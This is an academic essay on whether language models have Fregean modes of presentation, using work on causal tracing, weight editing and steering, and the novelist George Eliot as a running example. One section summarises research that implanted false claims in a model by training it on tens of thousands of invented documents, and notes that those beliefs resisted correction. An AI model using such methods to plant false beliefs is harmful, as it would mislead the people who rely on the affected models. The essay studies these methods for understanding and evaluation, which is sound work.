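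4. She keeps using it when irrelevant things change. For a model, these include the wording of the prompt.
5. When she learns that two of her files concern one object, the files merge.

### Reasoning without an identity premise

The second condition is the least familiar. *Frege's Puzzle is Here to Stay* (Valente and Boccardi, 2020) illustrates it with a short argument: Descartes is French, Descartes is a philosopher, so there is at least one French philosopher. We can see that this is valid without first checking that both premises are about the same man. John Campbell named this kind of reasoning "trading on identity".

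At some point a thinker has to treat two thoughts as being about one thing without inferring that they are. If the argument needed a hidden premise, that the Descartes of the first sentence is the Descartes of the second, that premise would contain names too. We would then need further premises to match its names with those in the other two sentences, and so on without end. The ancient astronomer can't treat her thoughts about Hesperus and Phosphorus as being about one thing in this way. She can combine what she knows about Hesperus with what she knows about Phosphorus only if someone tells her that they are the same.

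Two occurrences of a name can be spelled the same even when a thinker can't trade on their identity. Peter uses the name "Paderewski" for both the pianist and the prime minister, but he won't combine what he hears about them because he thinks they are different men. Valente and Boccardi therefore appeal to coordination, a relation between two occurrences of names that depends on whether the thinker believes they might be different names. This lets them distinguish trivial identities from merely uninformative ones. A librarian who has known for years that George Eliot was Mary Ann Evans learns nothing from hearing it again, but that is because of what she knows about literature, not because of the form of the sentence. A model could always say yes when asked whether the names belong to one woman, and still fail to use under one name what it has learned under the other.

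Kit Fine thinks that two thoughts can represent their object as the same without sharing a sense. On relationist views like his, Frege's account includes an unnecessary assumption. If relationists are right, a researcher could look for a link between two points in a model's processing, rather than for one item that recurs whenever the model thinks of George Eliot.

An evaluator can test for trading on identity with a pair of invented facts. One prompt states that George Eliot kept a parrot and that George Eliot spent a winter in Lyon. Another replaces the second "George Eliot" with "Mary Ann Evans". After each, the evaluator asks whether it follows that someone who kept a parrot spent a winter in Lyon. If the model reliably answers yes to the first prompt, but answers yes to the second only when given the extra premise that George Eliot was Mary Ann Evans, it is treating the names as two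 modes of presentation.

### Which conditions are necessary

Whether a mode of presentation needs a single vehicle depends on one's account of belief. Representationalists need one, and so do Crimmins and Perry, for whom a notion is a concrete item in a particular mind. Interpretationists and superficialists can do without one if the model's behaviour is coherent. Even a representationalist shouldn't require identical activations across contexts. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (Schüle 2024) explains that a network represents "play" differently in "the children play" and in "theatrical play". The activations for a name will also depend on the words before it. Some aspect of the activations, such as a direction, has to stay the same, and the rest of the network has to use it in the same way.

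Almost everyone needs the second condition. Fregeans count it as part of what it means for two thoughts to share a sense. Interpretationists need it because they could predict very little from a belief about George Eliot that lapsed whenever the conversation left her and came back. Russellians don't need it for a belief report to be true, since one guise on one occasion is enough, but they need it to explain what the model does next.

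The third condition applies more to belief than to modes of presentation. You may have a mental file on a stranger you once saw from a train and never act on it, though you would use it if someone asked you about her. The fourth condition makes a mode of presentation stable. Fred's two ways of thinking of the red ball lasted only as long as he looked at the mirrors, but they were still modes of presentation. The stability required depends on the belief report. A report about one conversation requires a mode that lasts for that conversation, while a report about a model in general requires one that recurs across thousands of conversations.

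The fifth condition is too strong. Brown knew that Dylan was Zimmerman and still kept the two apart. If she hadn't, she would have had trouble when her informant denied that they were the same man. Recanati himself holds that accepting an identity links two files, so that information can pass between them, without merging them. It seems enough to require that information starts to flow between the files when the thinker learns the identity and stops if she learns that the identification was mistaken.

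### Frege's triangle inside a network

A network's residual stream is the list of numbers it builds up for each token, layer by layer. In *Frege in the (Residual) Stream*, Paperno (2026) proposes that we can recover all three parts of Frege's account from it: an expression's form, sense and referent.

Form is the easiest to find. If researchers stop the network partway through and convert its internal values into words, they can often see words it is about to produce. For sense, Paperno cites features found by sparse auto-encoders, such as one for the Golden Gate Bridge that responds to pictures and to descriptions in several languages.

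When a model reads "Alice is in Paris, Bob is in Tokyo", it has to keep track of which referent is where. Researchers found that it gives Alice and Paris one shared tag and Bob and Tokyo another. These tags, which they named binding IDs, are neither words nor positions in the text. If an experimenter swaps the tags, the model answers as if Alice were in Tokyo. Chalmers describes related work by Jiahai Feng and colleagues, who used one probe to find names, another to find countries and a third to find which of them the model had bound together. Together, the probes let them read simple propositions from the activations, such as that Greg lives in Italy.

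Paperno's main case is a study with Yingjin Song and Albert Gatt of models that process both images and text. The researchers showed the models coloured shapes and asked questions such as whether the red circle was left or right of the blue square. They changed each case in one of two ways. They either swapped the shapes in the picture, which changes the world, or reversed the question to ask where the blue square was relative to the red circle, which changes only the description. They found one component of the activations that tracked a shape's position and another that tracked whether the shape was the thing to locate or the point of reference in the question. Altering the first component, without changing the picture or the question, reversed the models' answers in up to 75 to 94 percent of cases. Altering random directions had much weaker effects.

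Paperno compares the position component to a property of the referent and the other component to part of a sense. The experiment shows that a network can keep information about an object separate from information about how a sentence describes it. But the second component is very different from a Fregean sense of a name, because any shape can be the point of reference and a sense is supposed to pick out one object. The same models often correctly placed A to the left of B but then answered incorrectly when asked where B was relative to A, so a separate representation of an object does not guarantee that the model will draw even simple conclusions about it.

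### Four candidates for the vehicle

The tokens of a name are the simplest candidate for a stable mode of presentation, but a poor one. Peter has two mental files for a name with a single spelling. "J. M. Coetzee" and "J M Coetzee" are different strings of tokens, yet the models that Nishida and colleagues tested treated such pairs similarly. A prompt that mentions only "the author of *Middlemarch*" contains neither of the novelist's names, although a model may well identify her from the description.

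A better candidate is the representation that the network builds from the tokens over several layers. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) describes how this works for "Michael Jordan plays". Attention, which moves information between tokens, brings information about "Michael" to the position of "Jordan". Feed-forward layers, which work on one position at a time, combine the two names and add facts stored in the weights, including that Jordan plays basketball. Attention then carries this information to the position of "plays", where the network predicts "basketball". This is quite like taking a file from a cabinet, because the name identifies the file and the file's contents affect what the model writes.

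A feature from a sparse autoencoder could be the label on such a file. It may respond to a name, a description and a foreign word for the same thing, so it meets the fourth condition better than tokens do. But a single feature doesn't contain the information about its object, and it may also respond to similar things, as the Golden Gate Bridge feature does. A feature that responded to both George Eliot and Charlotte Brontë would be a concept of Victorian novelists, not a mode of presentation of either writer.

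The remaining candidate is the text of the conversation. If the curator tells the museum's model that the woman in the portrait wore a silver brooch, this information is in the prompt and not in the weights. The model can retrieve it by attending to activations that it computed from the text and stored. An experiment by Beckmann and Butlin suggests that the distinction between the text and these activations matters. They used a conversation that had led the model Qwen 3 32B to describe itself as a "ghost in the machine". Without changing the text, they altered the stored activations for the model's earlier replies by about 15 percent. When asked who it was, the model had described itself as the ghost ten times out of ten before the change, and it identified itself as a language model ten times out of ten afterward. They describe the result as preliminary, and it concerns the model's character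 rather than its view of a third person, but it shows that the text alone need not determine what the model carries forward.

Probably no single candidate does everything a mental file is supposed to do. The weights contain standing information that a name can call up, and the stored activations contain what the model has picked up in the conversation. The museum's model had a standing record under "George Eliot" and a temporary one for the woman in the portrait, but no link between them.

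### Causal tracing

To show that a representation is the vehicle of a belief, researchers have to change it and see what follows. In 2022 Kevin Meng, with Bau, Andonian and Belinkov, published a way to find where to intervene. The method, causal tracing, has three steps:

1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and save all its activations.
2. Run it again with the numbers for "The Eiffel Tower" corrupted, so that "Paris" becomes much less probable.
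3. Repeat the corrupted run, but restore the saved activations at one place in the network, and measure how far "Paris" recovers.

The causal effect of a place in the network is then:

effect = Pr("Paris" after restoring that place) − Pr("Paris" in the corrupted run)

If the probability falls from 0.80 to 0.05 and restoring one place brings it back to 0.55, the effect of that place is 0.50. As expected, places near the end of the network have a large effect, because they are about to produce the answer. The researchers also found large effects in the middle feed-forward layers while the network was processing the name of the subject, and concluded that the model recalls the fact there.

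Thibodeau (2022), in *But is it really in Rome?*, gives two reasons for caution. The results vary a good deal between prompts, and the experimenters restored ten neighbouring layers at once, so they had not found a single layer that contains the fact. Chalmers adds that causal tracing measures only a state's effects, whereas probes measure what the state correlates with. A vehicle for thinking about the Eiffel Tower should both carry information about the tower and guide what the model does with that information.

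### Editing a fact

Bau and colleagues went on to change the fact. Their method, rank-one model editing, treats a feed-forward layer as a memory. The subject's name produces a list of numbers k, the key, and the layer's weights W turn this into another list v = Wk, the value, which contains what the model will recall. To move the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the researchers choose a new value v* and change the weights so that the tower's key k* produces it. Leaving out a correction that protects other memories, the new weights are:

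W′ = W + (v* − Wk*)k*ᵀ / (k*ᵀk*)

For any other key k, the layer now produces:

W′k = Wk + s · (v* − Wk*), where s = (k*ᵀk) / (k*ᵀk*)

The number s measures how much the two keys overlap. For the original name, s is 1, so the layer outputs exactly v*. A name with an s of 0.9 receives 90 percent of the change, and a name with an s of 0 receives none. If an evaluator edits George Eliot's birthplace to Kent and the model then also places Mary Ann Evans in Kent, the two names probably have similar keys at that layer.

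She should check that Charlotte Brontë has not moved to Kent as well, since the keys of all Victorian novelists might overlap. If Mary Ann Evans stays in Warwickshire, this doesn't prove that the model has two separate files, because the two names might lead to a common representation in a later layer that the edit did not touch.

The project page for *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* distinguishes knowing a fact, which generalises across contexts, from saying words by rote. A model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome passed part of this test, because it gave directions to the tower that went past the Colosseum instead of only repeating the new sentence. Thibodeau found that the edit's effect depended on the words "Eiffel Tower" being in the prompt. When asked to name the famous tower in Paris, the edited model still said "Eiffel Tower", and in one reply it then added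 that the tower was in Rome.

Descriptions did no better than reversed questions. After an edit made French Jeff Bezos's mother tongue, the model generated text in which he had a French accent and was born in Quebec, but it gave Spanish as the language of the founder of Amazon. After another edit changed an actress's mother tongue from French to English, the model still answered "French" when the question referred to her as "the lead actress" of one of her films.

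Thibodeau also edited what the model said about where cheese comes from. This affected related words with different meanings ("cheddar", "feta" and "gouda") to varying degrees, but had no effect on "fromage", the French word for "cheese". We would expect this if the method changes whatever has a similar key, and if "cheese" and "fromage" have quite different keys in a model that learned mostly from English text. An edit to "cheddar" even affected answers about cheese more than answers about cheddar. Most of the tests used GPT-2, and Thibodeau warns that the results depended on the exact prompt. Later models that share more features between languages might behave differently.

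The reversal curse also affects facts that a model has learned in the ordinary way, so if an edited fact fails when reversed, we should first check how often the model's other facts of the same kind fail. The failure with "founder of Amazon" is more serious, provided that the model knew who founded Amazon. Such a test should include only descriptions that the model could connect with the name before the edit.

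### What newer editing studies find

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, compared three ways to implant a false belief in Llama 3.3 70B: stating it persuasively in the prompt, editing the weights with a more recent method, and training the model on 40,000 invented documents, such as news articles and textbook chapters, written as if the claim were true. They mixed these documents with the same number of ordinary web pages. They tried to implant 24 claims, some quite plausible and others absurd.

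One claim was that cakes normally bake at 450 degrees Fahrenheit, when the usual temperature is 350. The researchers had the model write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, instead of just asking it about the temperature. Training on documents and the prompt both influenced all three kinds of task. Directly editing the weights mostly did not, and it often implanted one consequence of a claim but left others untouched.

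They then challenged the beliefs by telling the model that it had just been trained on something false and should rely on common sense. The model often abandoned claims from the prompt but kept those it had learned from the documents. The results were similar when another model argued against the implanted claim over four turns. When they probed the model's internals, most claims from the documents also looked like genuine knowledge, except those that contradicted basic facts about the world. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

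An important reason the method worked was that the documents were varied; training on paraphrases generalised less well. This fits the comparison with files, since a model trained on a claim in a recipe, a textbook and a news report has learned several ways to retrieve it, while an edit changes only one. But these tests varied the task, not the subject's name. To test for a shared mode of presentation, an experimenter could train a model on documents that state an invented fact about George Eliot, using only her pen name, and then ask about it under the name Mary Ann Evans.

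An intervention can also change a model's answer without giving it a belief of the usual firmness. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) compares several ways of getting a model to expect the same thing, such as showing it a record of outcomes, telling it a rate, or steering it (adding a fixed list of numbers to its activations). The models can give the same answer but respond differently to new evidence. Depending on the question, a rate stated in the prompt either counted for as much as 54 observations or fixed the model's estimate however much evidence followed. If a stated rate of one half is worth 54 observations, six successes in a row should raise the estimate only to (27 + 6)/(54 + 6), or 55 percent. In two models with 8 billion weights, 16 new observations undid the expectation that steering had produced, while a neutral passage of the same length left it in place. The expectation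 persisted in a model with a different design.

An evaluator who steers a model to say that George Eliot was born in Kent may therefore get that answer however the question is worded, without having added anything lasting to the model's file on Eliot. The evaluator should also check how much contrary evidence it takes to change the answer, and compare this with how much it takes for a birthplace the model learned in training.

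### Weights, instance or persona

The conditions concern what a thinker does on different occasions, and it isn't obvious what counts as the thinker in the case of a language model. A standing file stored in the weights during training can recur in any conversation, but the weights don't change when a user supplies new information. An instance can use that information only until the conversation ends. If one curator tells the museum's model that the portrait shows George Eliot, the next curator's instance won't have that information. The second condition therefore fails between instances for anything that isn't in the weights.

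Instances of one model can acquire contradictory beliefs at the same time, for example when two users give them incompatible accounts of the same recent event. Beckmann and Butlin don't think this rules out a single mind that spans many instances. They compare such a mind to a person who believes different things at different times because of different experiences. But a person can usually remember the earlier experience, while neither instance has access to the other's.

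Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that we talk to a virtual entity tied to the conversation's memory, rather than to the abstract model or the hardware. He looks for something that processes what we type, lasts through the conversation, forms a unified system, and has the coherent beliefs and desires it appears to have. Because a service may switch models partway through a conversation, he settles on the thread, a series of instances that each take over the conversation from the one before.

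Beckmann and Butlin reject threads because a new model can't use the old one's stored activations and has to read the transcript and compute its own. They give the example of Claude writing a second line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Before starting the line, Claude had activated a feature for "rabbit", which guided it to "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". If another model had taken over after "His hunger", it might have ended the line with "habit".

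The same could happen to a mode of presentation. Suppose the service switches models after the first one has written the museum's caption. The new model might recognise Mary Ann Evans as George Eliot as soon as it reads the label on the portrait. It would have one file where the old model had two, although the transcript is the same and nobody has said that the names refer to the same person. Anyone reporting how "the chatbot" thinks of the novelist would have to say which model they mean. Moving the same model to another server is less of a problem, because the model recomputes almost exactly the same activations there.

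The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks that even this is not enough for a thinker to persist through a conversation, since little more than the transcript connects one step with the next. Beckmann and Butlin reply that attention carries much more than the transcript. In Llama 3 70B, a prediction that follows 100 tokens can draw on 64,000 channels from those tokens, some of which carry representations like the one for "rabbit". Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, also disagree with Birch and defend the view that a character in a conversation can have beliefs and psychological continuity, even if several models help to produce it.

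A persona might also be the believer. Beckmann and Butlin discuss evidence that a model has a few stable personas, including the helpful assistant, and that certain directions in its activations select between them. If so, we could attribute beliefs to the assistant across all conversations or only to the assistant in one conversation. A persona's beliefs are more coherent than those of a model that sometimes plays a villain. But the evidence for clear boundaries between personas is still partial, and a persona that spans conversations can't carry new information from one conversation to another.

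A model can change persona without changing files. Beckmann and Butlin suggest that personas largely share the same machinery, with the persona directions adjusting how the model uses it. They also cite work in which models convincingly played historical figures while keeping most of their usual representations of truth. Similarly, a barrister stops treating her client as innocent when she goes home, but she still thinks of him under the same mode of presentation. If a model's assistant persona and its Victorian clergyman persona disagree about George Eliot's morals, both may be drawing on the same information about her.

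Training can also change a belief across roles. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) describes ten models trained on the immediate reactions that a person with a certain core belief would have. Their choices then shifted towards that belief in other kinds of question, in other roles and in behaviour. The effect depended on presenting the reactions as the model's own replies. This is evidence that some beliefs belong to the weights and not only to one role, though it concerns general outlook rather than ways of thinking about a particular object.

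### Two stable modes or none

The invented model answers yes 96 percent of the time when the question names George Eliot and 58 percent when it names Mary Ann Evans. We can't tell from this whether the model has two stable modes of presentation or none, because we have seen only one wording for each name. Suppose two models, A and B, both produce these figures. An evaluator writes four paraphrases of the question and puts all five wordings to each model under both names, with 500 fresh conversations for each combination. The table gives the invented percentages of yes answers.

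| | Original | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, George Eliot | 96 | 95 | 97 | 94 | 98 | 96 |
| Model A, Mary Ann Evans | 58 | 60 | 55 | 61 | 56 | 58 |
| Model B, George Eliot | 96 | 52 | 81 | 60 | 71 | 72 |
| Model B, Mary Ann Evans | 58 | 90 | 66 | 79 | 47 | 68 |

To compare the effect of the name with the effect of the wording, she can use the intracluster correlation, which Smolin and Wilder used to compare stretches of reasoning. First she works out the variance of the five percentages for each name and takes the average of the two, w. Then she works out the variance of the two names' averages and subtracts w/5, because averages of five wordings would differ a little even if the name made no difference. The result is b, and the share of the variation that goes with the name is:

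share = b / (b + w)

For model A, the variances within the two names are 2.5 and 6.5, so w is 4.5. The averages 96 and 58 have a variance of 722, so b is 722 − 0.9, or 721.1. The share is 721.1/725.6, or about 0.99. For model B, the variances are 300.5 and 287.5, so w is 294. The averages 72 and 68 have a variance of 8. Subtracting 58.8 gives a negative number, so we set b to 0, and the share is also 0.

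Sampling can't explain model B's swings. With 500 conversations, the standard error of each percentage is at most about 2.2 points, while model B's answers differ by more than 40 points between wordings of one question. Model A's small differences could easily be due to sampling. If a model had a single mode of presentation for the novelist, we would expect small differences within each name, as in model A, but also nearly equal averages. (A share based on only two names is a rough estimate, so the evaluator should repeat the experiment with other writers who used pen names.)

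Model B's answers give the evaluator no reason to attribute a stable belief about the birthplace under either name. The model could still have a stable mode of presentation for the novelist but lack information about where she was born. To find out, the evaluator would have to ask about other things, such as what George Eliot wrote, and check whether rewording the questions changes the answers.

Model A treats the names differently, but a steady 58 percent can have two explanations. The model might have a file on Mary Ann Evans that leaves her birthplace uncertain, or it might have no file on her and answer yes 58 percent of the time about any English name it doesn't recognise. The evaluator can put the same five questions about an invented woman, Margaret Ann Ellis. If the answers again average 58 percent, the result for Evans is not evidence of a second mode. The evaluator can then ask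 whether each woman translated German theology and whether her father managed an estate, both of which are true of Evans. If model A gets these right for Evans in every wording and only guesses about Ellis, it has a stable way of thinking of Evans but no firm view of where she was born.

The evaluator could get further evidence by editing model A's weights to change George Eliot's birthplace to Kent. Suppose the model then usually answers no to all five questions that use the pen name. If the answers about Mary Ann Evans stay near 58 percent, the two names probably lead to different information, at least at the edited layer. If those answers also fall sharply, but the answers about Ellis and Charlotte Brontë don't, the two names share more information inside the model than its original answers suggested.
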